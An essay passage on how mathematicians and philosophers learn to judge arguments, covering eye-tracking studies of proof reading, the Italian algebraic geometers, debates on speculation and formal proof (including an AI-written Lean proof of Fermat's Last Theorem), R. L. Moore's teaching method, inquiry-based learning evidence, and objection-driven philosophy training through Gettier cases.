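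In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University while they judged six arguments. Three of the arguments contained clear mistakes, which only the mathematicians reliably caught. Every mathematician rejected one of these three, a version of the remainder-1 argument, but only 55% of the students did.

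Students and mathematicians took about the same time overall, but students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae and mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent roughly the same number of seconds on the formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which carry most of the logic. The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per argument, compared with 53 for the students. Most of the extra movements went back and forth between neighbouring lines, as if the mathematicians were checking how one line followed from the last.

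To test this explanation, Inglis and Alcock sorted the steps of the remainder-1 argument by whether they needed a justification. Mathematicians went back and forth 14.9 more times at steps that needed one than at steps that didn't, while students did so 5.0 more times. This fits the explanation, but six of the eight steps needed a justification, so part of the gap between the groups may be because mathematicians reread more everywhere.

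Several of Weber's mathematicians had said they skim a proof for its structure before reading the details, but the eye movements showed no sign of this. On average, mathematicians were halfway through their reading time before they first looked at the last line. One of them said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, although her eye movements showed otherwise. The arguments were short, and people may well skim a 40-page paper. Still, as Polanyi would have expected, a supervisor's advice on how to read a proof may not describe what the supervisor does.

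The mathematicians disagreed about the three arguments that had no clear mistakes. Five of the 12 rejected one that the Seldens had called "the real thing", and they split six to six on another, which concerned the number *e*. Some complaints were about style, but one mathematician objected that the argument lacked definitions of exponentials and logarithms. Textbooks define them in different orders, so a fact that is a definition in one book needs a proof in another.

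In a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus, and they also disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. The difference between applied and pure mathematicians suggests that training in a field affects the standard, and that the disagreement didn't arise only because some people missed an error.

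However, we can't tell from one disputed argument how often mathematicians disagree. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments to judge. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. There was a strong consensus on typical proofs.

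The experiments suggest that mathematicians share a standard for ordinary proofs and are good at spotting false steps in short ones. They disagree about what an author may assume and how much may be left out. A student who learns from only one supervisor may mistake that person's preferences for the standard of the whole subject, which is a good reason to have others read the thesis.

### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

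Mathematicians across a whole field can lose track of which steps in a proof are safe to leave out. Algebraic geometry studies the curves, surfaces and higher-dimensional shapes that polynomial equations define. Italian mathematicians led the field from about 1885 to 1935. Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques sorted surfaces into their main types, and the younger Francesco Severi took their methods further.

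The Italian geometers relied on a trained geometric imagination in their arguments. If complex numbers are allowed, every horizontal line meets the parabola *y* = *x*² in two points, except the line *y* = 0, which touches it only at the bottom. Geometers count that point twice so that the total stays the same as the line moves. It is much harder to decide how many times to count a point where surfaces or higher-dimensional shapes meet. The Italians often moved the shapes into a convenient position, counted there, and assumed that the answer held for every position. They often gave an argument for the typical case in place of one that covered every case.

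In 1904 Enriques published a proof of a fundamental theorem about families of curves on a surface, and Severi soon offered his own. Severi didn't point out until 1921 that the reasoning had a serious gap. Henri Poincaré had meanwhile proved the theorem by other methods, so it was true, but Enriques and Severi quarrelled over a geometric proof for years and neither found a sound one. Other claims were false, including Severi's 1946 claim that a surface defined by an equation of degree six has at most 52 nodes, points where the surface pinches like the tip of a double cone. Fifty years later Wolf Barth constructed one with 65.

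One plausible explanation is that the founders had worked through so many examples that they usually knew which steps were safe. Their successors inherited the style and applied it to harder problems, where experience with simple surfaces was a poorer guide. An error could also go unnoticed for decades, so geometers had little of the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein think intuition needs.

Oscar Zariski, who had studied under all three men in Rome before moving to the United States, published a survey of their theory of surfaces in 1935. While trying to set out the proofs, he became convinced that the subject needed new foundations. He rebuilt much of it with the algebra that Emmy Noether and Wolfgang Krull had developed, which let a reader check what happens at points where pictures are unreliable. Bartel van der Waerden and André Weil defined precisely how many times an intersection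 counts. Later geometers proved the classification of surfaces again by modern methods and found that most of it was correct.

The Italian algebraic geometers were often right, but eventually outsiders couldn't tell when. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn write in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993) that the school "collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation", and that in 1946 Weil still felt he had to defend his interest in the subject.

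### Whether to label speculation

Jaffe and Quinn used the Italian school as a warning. Physicists such as Edward Witten were producing striking mathematical ideas without proofs, and some mathematicians wanted to follow them. Jaffe and Quinn compared proof to experiment in the natural sciences and argued that speculation goes astray without it. They also argued that readers can't tell which results to rely on, and that if a speculator has already claimed full credit for a theorem, nobody else has much reason to spend years filling in the details.

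They thought students were at particular risk. They argued that mathematicians who speculate successfully have usually acquired their intuition through disciplined work, and that students who skip that stage may end up "unable to do more than manipulate jargon". They offered no data for this, but it fits their account of the Italian school.

Jaffe and Quinn would allow speculation if authors labeled it, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and left a major share of the credit for whoever supplied the proof. They also wanted journals to stop publishing announcements of results unless a journal had accepted the full paper.

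Thurston had conjectured that every three-dimensional space of a certain kind breaks into pieces with standard geometries, and had proved a large part of this. Jaffe and Quinn used him as one of their cautionary examples, complaining that he never fully published the proof and that it became a roadblock for many researchers. Thurston wrote *On proof and progress in mathematics* in reply. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), people who quote the essay often forget this context.

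Thurston described two episodes from his career. As a young man he proved dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and published the most important ones in conventional papers. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and students were hearing that he was solving all its open problems. He blamed this partly on papers that outsiders found too hard to learn from, and partly on the impression that he would take all the credit. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent notes explaining how he thought to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, was slow to publish proofs, and left theorems for others to prove. That field thrived, and he concluded that mathematicians had wanted his ways of thinking more than his proofs.

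The comparison is only suggestive, because the two fields differed in other ways and Thurston was judging his own work. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised Thurston's essay but said it steered away from honest labelling and from the goal of getting proofs into the written record.

Thurston's own example of how mathematicians come to trust a result supports both sides. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Experts quickly believed the proof on the strength of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Reviewers then found a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994. The experts were right about the approach, but they had accepted an incomplete proof.

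What a student needs from a paper depends largely on whether they can talk to its author. A student down the corridor from Thurston could ask him about a missing step, and would learn more from his answer than from a complete paper. A student elsewhere, or one reading 30 years later, has only the paper and needs to know which parts the author proved. Jaffe and Quinn's labels take little effort and help the second student without hurting the first.

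### Proofs checked by computer

In 1994 Thurston thought formal proofs were out of reach for the time being and mostly irrelevant, though he expected computers to help people write them before long. Mathematicians now use proof assistants such as Lean. A user writes the definitions and the proof in a programming language, and a program checks every step. Lean would not accept "clearly" in the argument about primes. The user would have to prove the fact about products, find it in a library, or use a tool that proves it automatically.

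In September 2026 Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* (2026) reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of code in 11 days. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. Reading the code nonstop at one line per second would take about five months.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself. He explains in *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, that the code follows a 1995 exposition of the original proof, whereas his own project uses a more modern one. *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* (2025), which treats an easier special case, predicted that his project would probably take several years.

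Columbia DAPLab (2026) reports that earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of their own work and duplicated each other's. The agents succeeded with a shared platform, Prove2Me, that records every statement and the statements it depends on. Thurston's colleagues kept much of this kind of information in their heads.

Mathematicians already believed Fermat's Last Theorem, and The Next Web reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The result does show that AI systems can now fill in the steps that human authors leave out, even in a very long proof. But people still have to trust the checker. A few days after the announcement, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that let Lean accept a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed it. People also have to make sure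 that the formal statement means what they intended, which Lean can't check.

### Proofs that nobody has digested

In a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao asked what mathematicians should do if AI systems can soon handle a reasonable share of research problems. In the essay based on the lecture, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), he argues that solving a problem is only the start. Someone must also verify the proof and explain it clearly, other mathematicians must accept and use it, and the best results eventually go into textbooks. AI speeds up the early stages most, so he expects "proof indigestion", with proofs piling up at every later stage. A website that collects Paul Erdős's problems already has dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for.

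Tao also thinks that a proof can be too polished. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave traces, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark. Readers can see from these traces where to slow down, and he considers them one of the main ways a field passes on its tacit knowledge. He reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he annotated in frustration when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. An AI system may present the hard steps and the routine ones as equally easy, leaving students no visible difficulties to work through.

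He thinks a result should be published only if its authors can give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it that properly credits earlier work. He considers a proof that no human can explain incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Yisu (2026), in *AI × Learning*, a teaching digest from Duke Kunshan University, compares this test to an oral defence. The comparison fits because a doctoral candidate already has to answer questions about every part of a thesis.

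The test is harder to apply to very large proofs. Jaffe and Quinn estimate that the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up 15,000 journal pages. The specialists who wrote it could answer detailed questions about their own parts, but nobody could do so for all of it. The test also depends on who is in the audience. Authors could use an AI system to prepare a fluent lecture on a proof they barely understand, and only someone who knew the field would think to ask the question that exposed them.

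Tao wants tight limits on AI in training, because producing correct homework does not make someone a mathematician. Matt Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), reports that some mathematicians are angry that students use language models to avoid the struggle that teaches them to persist. A model can easily fill in the missing step about primes that leave remainder 3, but the student may still need a supervisor to ask why the same sentence fails for primes that leave remainder 1.

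## Learning mathematics by proving everything oneself

Students usually learn to write proofs partly by reading other people's. In the Moore method, the teacher gives them axioms and statements of theorems, and they find every proof without lectures, books or help. Robert Lee Moore taught this way at the University of Texas from 1920 to 1969. He worked in point-set topology, which studies ideas such as nearness and connectedness in very general collections of points.

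Moore had learned this way himself. *The Genesis of the Moore Method* (Zitarelli, 2021) describes how, as a boy, Moore would read a theorem, cover the proof and look at it only if he couldn't prove the theorem himself. As a graduate student in Chicago, he found lectures dull and tried to finish each proof before the lecturer did. He developed his teaching method at the University of Pennsylvania between 1911 and 1920, and used it in Texas until he was 86.

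### Moore's classes at Texas

In *The Moore method*, F. Burton Jones describes the classes he took as one of Moore's doctoral students. Moore began his graduate topology course by choosing who could take it. If students had already studied topology or read much about it, he turned them away or taught them separately. He wanted the class to be as "homogeneously ignorant" as possible so that the competition between students would be fair.

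He then stated a few axioms and gave an example or two of what they might describe. He read definitions and theorems aloud from his own book while the students copied them down. They had to go away and prove the theorems, and find examples showing that none of the assumptions could be weakened or dropped.

R. L. Moore's students had to prove theorems on their own. Anna Mullikin, one of his doctoral students at Pennsylvania, recalled that students used to look up his published work in the library, and that he removed them from the class if he found out. He also removed a nun who had asked Mullikin for help. According to the University of Texas at Austin, doctoral students could consult the literature later, but mainly to check that their theses were original.

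At the next meeting Moore asked someone to prove the first theorem. Once he knew the students' abilities, he usually called on the weakest first. Paul Halmos, a mathematician who admired Moore's teaching and disliked much else about him, thought this stopped the best student from giving all the lectures and made the class fiercely competitive, because nobody wanted to stay at the bottom. In the extract in MacTutor's *Paul Halmos describes the Moore method*, he writes that students still working on a theorem often left the room while somebody else proved it.

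When a proof had a flaw, everyone waited for the student at the board to repair it, and Moore did not help. A student who couldn't repair it sat down. Moore then called on the next student, or saved the theorem for another day if the difficulty was interesting enough. Accounts differ on how much classmates could say. Halmos says they had a duty to point out a mistake and could correct it, while the Mathematical Association of America's *Transformative Experiences Through Inquiry-Based Learning Highlight Moore Conference* says they could ask questions but not help.

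Some theorems stayed unproved all year, though a later class usually settled them. Occasionally a student improved on one of Moore's theorems, and Moore then called it by the student's name. Others produced new results. Mullikin presented hers at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society (AMS) in October 1919, a month into her second year with him. Moving from known theorems to open problems may have felt less abrupt for Moore's students than for students elsewhere, because they had never been able to look up the answers.

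### Four statements about limit points

A short sequence about points on a line shows how such a class works. Moore's own course started from more abstract axioms. Call *p* a limit point of a set *M* if every open interval containing *p* (an interval without its endpoints) also contains a point of *M* other than *p*. The set 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on has 0 as a limit point, although 0 does not belong to it. An instructor might ask the class to prove four statements:

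1. If every point of *H* belongs to *K*, then every limit point of *H* is a limit point of *K*.
2. If *p* is a limit point of *M*, then every open interval containing *p* contains infinitely many points of *M*.
3. If *p* is a limit point of the set that combines *H* and *K*, then *p* is a limit point of *H* or a limit point of *K*.
4. Every infinite set of points between 0 and 1 has a limit point.

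Statement 1 follows directly from the definition. Proving Statement 2 takes one idea, which is to shrink the interval. If an interval around *p* contained only finitely many points of *M*, a smaller one around *p* would miss all of them except perhaps *p*, so *p* would not be a limit point. A set with finitely many points therefore has no limit points.

For statement 3, a student might argue that every open interval containing *p* contains another point of the combined set, that this point belongs to *H* or to *K*, and that *p* is therefore a limit point of *H* or of *K*. The statement is true, but this argument does not prove it. For *p* to be a limit point of *H*, every such interval must contain a point of *H* other than *p*, and the student has shown only that each interval contains such a point from one set or the other. The point might come from *H* in one interval and from *K* in the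 next.

A classmate might ask which of the two sets the student means. If the student can't answer, the class can look for a counterexample to the argument, even though the statement is true. Jones says that students seldom encounter this kind of work outside their own research. For a counterexample, suppose there are infinitely many sets, the first containing only the number 1, the second only 1/2, the third only 1/3, and so on. The combined set has 0 as a limit point, so the same argument would show that 0 is a limit point of one of the sets. But each set has a single point, so by statement 2 it has no limit points. A correct proof must therefore use the fact that there are only two sets.

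With that hint, someone may find the proof. Suppose *p* is a limit point of neither *H* nor *K*. Then some open interval around *p* contains no other point of *H*, and some open interval around *p* contains no other point of *K*. Their overlap is also an open interval around *p*, and it contains no other point of either set, so *p* is not a limit point of the combined set. With infinitely many sets, the overlap of all the intervals could be *p* alone, and the proof would fail.

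A lecturer could present this proof in two minutes. Moore's students might spend a week on it, but they would learn why the overlap matters.

### What became of Moore's students

Moore supervised 50 doctoral students between 1916 and 1969. A list kept by the University of Texas at Austin shows that three of them became president of the AMS and five became president of the Mathematical Association of America, including two who held both offices. R. H. Bing and Edwin Moise did important work on three-dimensional spaces. Mary Ellen Rudin and Richard Anderson, who were once the only two students in a class, each led the development of a new branch of topology.

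Moore's admirers also cite publication figures. Jones quotes a 1957 survey of people who earned mathematics doctorates in the United States and Canada between 1915 and 1954. Of those from Texas, 25% were among the most productive 15% in the country, compared with 20% from Princeton, 16% from Harvard and 8% from Chicago. Devlin's Angle (2015), a column by the mathematician Keith Devlin, reports that among graduates of the 1950s, Moore's students averaged 7.1 publications each, compared with 6.3 for Tulane, the best department in a national survey.

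Both comparisons are weaker than they look. The 1957 figures cover everyone who earned a mathematics doctorate at Texas, including students Moore did not supervise. Devlin's figures compare one supervisor with whole departments, and some supervisors at Harvard must also have had students who published more than the Harvard average. Only 12 of Moore's students graduated in the 1950s, so one or two prolific students could account for his lead over Tulane.

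Many of Moore's students also entered a narrow field. Several wrote theses on spirals in the plane, which have attracted little interest outside his circle. Bing used to say that he still had 48 of the 50 reprints of the article based on his thesis. Some who had successful careers wished they had learned more mathematics as students, particularly the algebraic methods other topologists were using. Most of those who went on to supervise made sure their own students learned some algebra.

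The ban on reading caused some of this. Jones found that after a few months of proving things for themselves, students didn't want to read mathematics, and Moore complained that his students couldn't read it when he finally wanted them to. Jones therefore banned reading only until Christmas, then had students work through a standard textbook by themselves. Most of the final examination was on that book.

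### How far selection explains the results

Moore refused to teach Black students. The American Mathematical Society, of which he was once president, now disavows his racist views and behaviour in *24. Robert Lee Moore*. Vivienne Malone-Mayes entered the doctoral programme at Texas in 1962. In a 1975 speech recounted in Baylor Magazine's *A Remarkable Legacy*, she said that one professor had kept her out of his class because he did not teach Black people and thought educating women wasted taxpayers' money. The magazine doesn't name him, but other accounts identify him as Moore. (Six of his 50 doctoral students were women.) Malone-Mayes also couldn't join her supervisor and classmates when they discussed mathematics over coffee, because the café they went to would not serve her.

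Malone-Mayes and Llayron Clarkson were among the first Black Americans to earn mathematics doctorates in the South, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Remembering and Celebrating UT Austin's First Black Math Ph.D.s*. John Kline, Moore's first doctoral student, supervised two Black mathematicians at Pennsylvania. One of them, W. W. S. Claytor, then did postdoctoral work with Raymond Wilder, another of Moore's students. So Moore's prejudice kept out people whom his own students thought worth training.

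Moore also selected students by recruiting promising ones from his calculus classes. Of his last 23 doctoral students, 19 had taken lower-level courses from him or his colleagues, so he could often watch people work for years before taking them on. Former students also sent him people. Mullikin, who became a schoolteacher, taught Mary-Elizabeth Hamstrom and directed her to Kline, who sent her to Moore. Students who hated the method could leave, and these sources don't record how many did.

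On the other hand, Moore doesn't seem to have relied on students who already looked like future mathematicians. Bing had been a high-school teacher and football coach, and Jones hinted that Moore did not recognise Bing's talent at first. Wilder came to Texas to study actuarial mathematics. Jones was a chemistry student when he switched to Moore. A department that chose students by their grades in advanced mathematics might have missed all three.

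Moore's record doesn't settle whether he made his students into mathematicians or gave them a chance to find out that they could be. His classes required students to find proofs alone, which is practice for research and also a good test of whether someone can do it. Selection probably explains a large part of his record. Separating its effect from that of his teaching would have required randomly assigning similar students to his classes and to ordinary ones, which nobody did.

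### Inquiry-based learning

Later teachers softened Moore's method. In inquiry-based learning, students still work through a planned sequence of problems and present their solutions, but they often work in groups and the instructor guides the discussion. The evaluations below all concern undergraduates, most of whom will never write a thesis.

*Benefits for Women and Men of Inquiry-Based Learning in College Mathematics* (Laursen, Hassi and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of courses at four American universities between 2008 and 2010. Observers first visited 31 inquiry-based sections and 11 others to check that the teaching differed. Students in the inquiry-based sections spent 27% of class time listening to the instructor, compared with 87% in the other sections.

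At the end of term, 544 students in inquiry-based courses and 358 in lecture courses rated how much they had gained. The inquiry-based students reported more on every measure, but the differences were fairly small, at 0.24 standard deviations for understanding and thinking, 0.26 for confidence and attitude, and 0.31 for working with others. The gap between men and women in lecture courses was larger, with men reporting 0.46 standard deviations more gain in understanding and thinking. In inquiry-based courses, men and women reported nearly equal gains. Women's later grades were as good as men's after either kind of course, so the lectures seem to have affected women's sense of what they had learned more than their performance.

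These are students' own ratings, and students chose their courses to some extent, although Laursen and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure. The inquiry-based classes they observed averaged 19 students and the lecture classes 48. That difference was not statistically significant, but there were only 11 lecture sections, so class size may still have affected the ratings. The Educational Advancement Foundation, which paid for the study, also promotes Moore's legacy.

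Grades are more objective evidence. Two members of the team examined the records of 3,212 students who took one of three courses at two of the universities. Students from inquiry-based sections did at least as well as the others in later mathematics courses. The clearest benefit was for students with weak earlier grades who took an introduction to proof. Those from inquiry-based sections averaged 2.41 out of 4 in later required courses, compared with 1.95 for similar students from ordinary sections. Students with good earlier grades, who were the most likely to go on to a doctorate, got about the same later grades from either kind of section, though some had little room to improve.

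Test scores are less encouraging for women. In 2020 Estrella Johnson and colleagues reported that, among 522 abstract algebra students, men outperformed women in the inquiry-based classes but not in the comparison classes. Reinholz, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *When Active Learning is Inequitable*, studied 20 inquiry-based classrooms, found a similar gap that was absent from the comparison sample, and linked it to how much women participated. This doesn't contradict Laursen's results, since women may feel they gained as much as men and still score lower on a test. But who gets to talk matters more when students do much of the talking. Moore called on people in order, whereas in a discussion without such a rule the most confident students can do most of the talking.

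### The dispute over minimal guidance

Some psychologists think beginners shouldn't learn this way. In 2006 Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued that teaching with minimal guidance fails because people can hold only a few unfamiliar things in mind at once, so a beginner searching for a solution has little capacity left for learning. They cited experiments in which students who studied worked examples later did better than students who had practiced solving the same kind of problem. They accepted that the advantage of guidance shrinks as students learn more.

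The following year, Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Golan Duncan and Clark Chinn objected that inquiry-based courses include a lot of guidance, and that Kirschner and colleagues had wrongly grouped them with courses that leave students to discover everything. Deanna Kuhn replied that the best way to teach depends on what students are supposed to learn, and that telling them the answer won't be enough if they need to learn how to investigate a question.

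Later evidence supports both sides. In 2011 Louis Alfieri and colleagues combined the results of 164 studies. Students left to discover things without help learned 0.38 standard deviations less than students who received explicit instruction. Students who had help with discovery, such as feedback or prompts to explain their reasoning, did 0.30 standard deviations better than students taught in other ways.

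Moore's classes don't fit neatly into either group. He gave no worked examples, but students who had tried and failed to prove a theorem could then watch a classmate prove it, already knowing where the difficulty lay. They also got immediate criticism of their own attempts. Kirschner and colleagues' argument is stronger against using the method to teach a large body of known mathematics, where Moore's students did have gaps in their knowledge, than against using it to train researchers, who have to work on problems for which nobody can provide a worked example. The experiments in this dispute mostly measure how well people learn established material, so they can't show whether Moore's students became better at proving new theorems.

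### What the instructor has to prepare

Moore said little in class, but he had already put a great deal of work into choosing and ordering the theorems. Jones reports that one follower of the method, J. S. MacNerney, spent two years devising a sequence that would take students to a central theorem of complex analysis in one quarter.

Statement 4, about limit points, shows why the sequence matters. It is much harder than the other three, and a weak class might make no progress on it for weeks. The instructor could insert a lemma that if an interval contains infinitely many points of a set, so does at least one of its halves. Students who have proved this may think of halving the interval repeatedly, so that the halves close in on a limit point. Jones would add such lemmas for a weak group and leave them out for a strong one. He also liked to introduce a useful idea casually, weeks before students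 needed it, so that they later felt they had discovered it themselves.

The instructor also has to know which statements are true. When a student gives a bad proof of a true statement, the instructor can wait, because the student can find a correct one. Jones sometimes slipped a false statement into the list and asked students to prove it, but he knew it was false and that they could find a counterexample. With an open question, the instructor may not know whether the statement is true, and waiting could waste months.

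Jones taught a summer course on Hilbert space, a kind of infinite-dimensional geometry, from a 1928 paper by John von Neumann. When he told von Neumann about it, von Neumann said that it would take a very good class. Jones agreed that the class was good, but he thought the students had a far easier job than von Neumann had, because someone had already stated the ideas and laid out the theorems in order.

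## How philosophers are trained through objections

Moore's students faced objections when they presented a proof, but a sound proof ended the discussion. Philosophy students face objections at every stage of their training, and even a good argument seldom ends the discussion. They have to learn which objections matter and what to do about them.

### From the tutorial to the oral examination

Philosophy undergraduates at Oxford and Cambridge regularly write essays and discuss each one with a tutor, alone or in a small group. At Cambridge they write at least eight in an eight-week term, according to the Faculty of Philosophy's *Guide to College Supervisions*. Students traditionally read the essay aloud, though many tutors now want it in advance. *How to write your philosophy essay*, a guide by an Oxford tutor, explains that the essay is meant to turn a confusion of half-understood ideas into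 one definite argument, and that it needn't be original or give the student's final view. Until the student has that argument, hearing objections only adds to the confusion.

Suppose a tutor asks whether people can be to blame for what they believe, and a student argues as follows:

1. People are to blame only for what they choose.
2. Nobody chooses what to believe.
3. So nobody is to blame for a belief.

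Suppose a student argues that people are to blame only for what they choose, that nobody chooses their beliefs, and that nobody is therefore to blame for a belief. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the tutor looks for a false premise. The tutor points out that a drunk driver who can't brake in time doesn't choose to hit a pedestrian but is to blame for it. The student replies that the driver chose to drink. This is reasonable, but it changes the first premise, which now allows blame for the results of a choice as well as for the choice. The tutor then brings up an example that W. K. Clifford published in 1877, about a shipowner who put aside his doubts and talked himself into believing that his old ship was safe. His belief resulted from his choices, so the argument no longer shows that he is blameless. The student can retreat to the narrower conclusion that nobody is to blame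 for a belief unless it results from an earlier choice, or look for a better argument.

The tutor may not believe any of these objections. The Cambridge guide tells students that a tutor who rejects an answer may be playing devil's advocate and inviting them to think further. In Daily Nous' *Philosophical Norms & Cancel Culture*, the Toronto philosopher Joseph Heath observes that philosophers distinguish entertaining a claim from affirming it, which people outside the subject often don't expect. Tutorials can still be bruising. Palfreyman, in *The Oxford Tutorial*, quotes a 1990s undergraduate who compared the best ones to the BBC programme *Newsnight*, with the tutor as Jeremy Paxman, an interviewer famous for harrying politicians.

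In a graduate seminar, a student hears objections from a dozen people who start from different assumptions. Suppose the student argues that people can be blamed only for what results from their choices. One participant might describe a man who grew up in an isolated village where everyone despised outsiders, and who came to despise them too. None of his choices led to this attitude, yet many people would blame him for it. Another participant may think he is merely unlucky. The student can agree that he is not to blame, give up the thesis, or distinguish between blaming the man and thinking badly of him.

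When a supervisor writes comments on a thesis chapter, they can catch problems that nobody would notice in conversation. They might point out that the reply about the villager depends on separating blame from other criticism, while an earlier chapter used "blame" for both. After a talk, the student has only seconds to answer a stranger, who might object that nobody chooses to feel malice either, so the same argument would excuse malicious people. In the oral examination, the examiners have read the whole thesis and can pursue one objection for as long as they like. They may ask what would be left of the thesis if the villager really were to blame. They can pass a thesis they think is false if the candidate has defended it well.

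### Six common objections

Halbach (2019), in *Writing Philosophy Essays*, tells Oxford students who find an argument unconvincing to say at least whether the argument itself is faulty, its premises are false, or both. Most objections a student meets are of six kinds.

| Objection | What the critic claims | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | A general claim fails in a particular case. | "Lying is always wrong." But a householder may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. |
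| False premise | The argument starts from something untrue. | "Every society has condemned slavery, so it is wrong." Many societies defended it. |
| Ambiguity | A word changes its meaning partway through. | "Laws need a lawgiver, and nature has laws, so nature has a lawgiver." Laws of nature are regularities, not commands. |
| Invalid step | The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the premises are true. | "Every event has a cause, so one thing caused every event." Everyone has a mother, but nobody is the mother of everyone. |
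| Proves too much | The same reasoning would establish something absurd. | Anselm argued that the greatest conceivable being must exist. Gaunilo replied that the greatest conceivable island would then have to exist too. |
| Begs the question | Only someone who already accepted the conclusion would accept a premise. | "Scripture is reliable because God wrote it, and we know he wrote it because scripture says so." |

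The invalid step about causes is the same mistake as the bad proof about limit points in the previous section.

These objections call for different replies. A student may be able to replace a false premise with a true one, or fix the meaning of an ambiguous word and see whether the argument survives. The Oxford tutor's guide gives the example of "leads to". Saying that a claim leads to an unacceptable one is a fatal objection if the first claim implies the second, but it is not an objection if the first only makes readers think of the second. Gaunilo's reply is useful because it shows that Anselm's argument contains a mistake, but it doesn't show where, and philosophers still disagree about that.

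Refuting an argument also leaves open whether its conclusion is true. Slavery is wrong even though the argument in the table is bad.

### Knowledge as justified true belief

Many students learn how objections build on one another by studying attempts to define knowledge. Someone who correctly guesses which horse will win a race doesn't know that it will win, apparently because they have no good reason to believe it. This suggests that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that a person knows something exactly when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

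Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, attacked the definition of knowledge as justified true belief in three pages. He began by assuming that people can be justified in believing something false, and that if they are justified in believing one thing and deduce another from it, they are justified in believing the second as well.

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job and, without realising it, has ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket.

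In Gettier's other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones is actually driving a rented car, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona.

Each condition in a definition must be necessary, and all of them together must be sufficient. Gettier's cases challenge only their sufficiency, and one such case is enough to refute it, however many ordinary cases the definition gets right. Students also learn to check what a counterexample assumes. A defender of the definition could deny that justified beliefs are ever false. Smith's belief would then not be justified, since company presidents can be wrong. But this reply does more damage to the definition than the counterexample did, because people would also know almost nothing that they had read or heard from others.

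A better repair addresses what the two cases have in common, which is that Smith reasons from a false premise. In the first case the premise is that Jones will get the job, and in the second it is that Jones owns a Ford. Later in 1963, Michael Clark proposed that knowledge must rest on true grounds. A simple version of this repair adds a fourth condition to the definition, that the person didn't rely on a false premise. A clause about coins would have dealt with only one of the cases, so the student learns to look for the source of a problem.

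The new condition may be too strict. In 2005 Ted Warfield described a speaker who counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He has counted someone twice, so there are only 52. His premise is false, but he surely knows he has enough handouts. A defender of the condition can reply that the speaker's belief didn't depend on the exact number, but then has to explain what it means for a belief to depend on a premise.

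The condition also seems too lenient. In a case that Alvin Goldman published in 1976 and credited to Carl Ginet, Henry is driving through the countryside and has a clear view of a real barn. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry doesn't infer that it is a barn from anything false, yet he could easily have been looking at a fake. Many philosophers conclude that he doesn't know it is a barn. If they are right, a repair that handled both of Gettier's cases fails on a new one. Halbach warns students that a solution may work for the examples they know and fail on others in the literature.

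Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. This gives the expected answer that Henry doesn't know he sees a barn, because he would have been fooled by a fake. Saul Kripke objected with a version of the case in which Henry is looking at a red barn and none of the fakes can be red. If there had been no red barn there, Henry would not have believed there was one, so he meets Nozick's condition for knowing that he sees a red barn. But if there had been no barn at all, he might have seen a fake of another colour and believed it was a barn, so he fails the condition for knowing that he sees a barn. It is very odd to say that he knows it is a red barn but doesn't know it is a barn. The student learns from this that an objection can work before anyone agrees on whether Henry has knowledge.

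Linda Zagzebski explained in 1994 why such repairs keep failing. If a false belief can meet every condition in a definition except truth, a critic can take a case where bad luck makes the belief false, then add good luck that makes it true after all. The definition will count this lucky belief as knowledge. A definition can avoid this objection by requiring conditions that guarantee truth, but it then risks excluding much of what people ordinarily know.

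Philosophers also disagree about the cases. Ernest Sosa thinks Henry does have one kind of knowledge. Timothy Williamson thinks that nobody can define knowledge as belief plus something else and that philosophers should stop trying. A student may therefore look for another condition, reject the judgment about a case, or abandon the search for a definition, with nothing like a finished proof to show which choice is right.

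### What a supervisor adds

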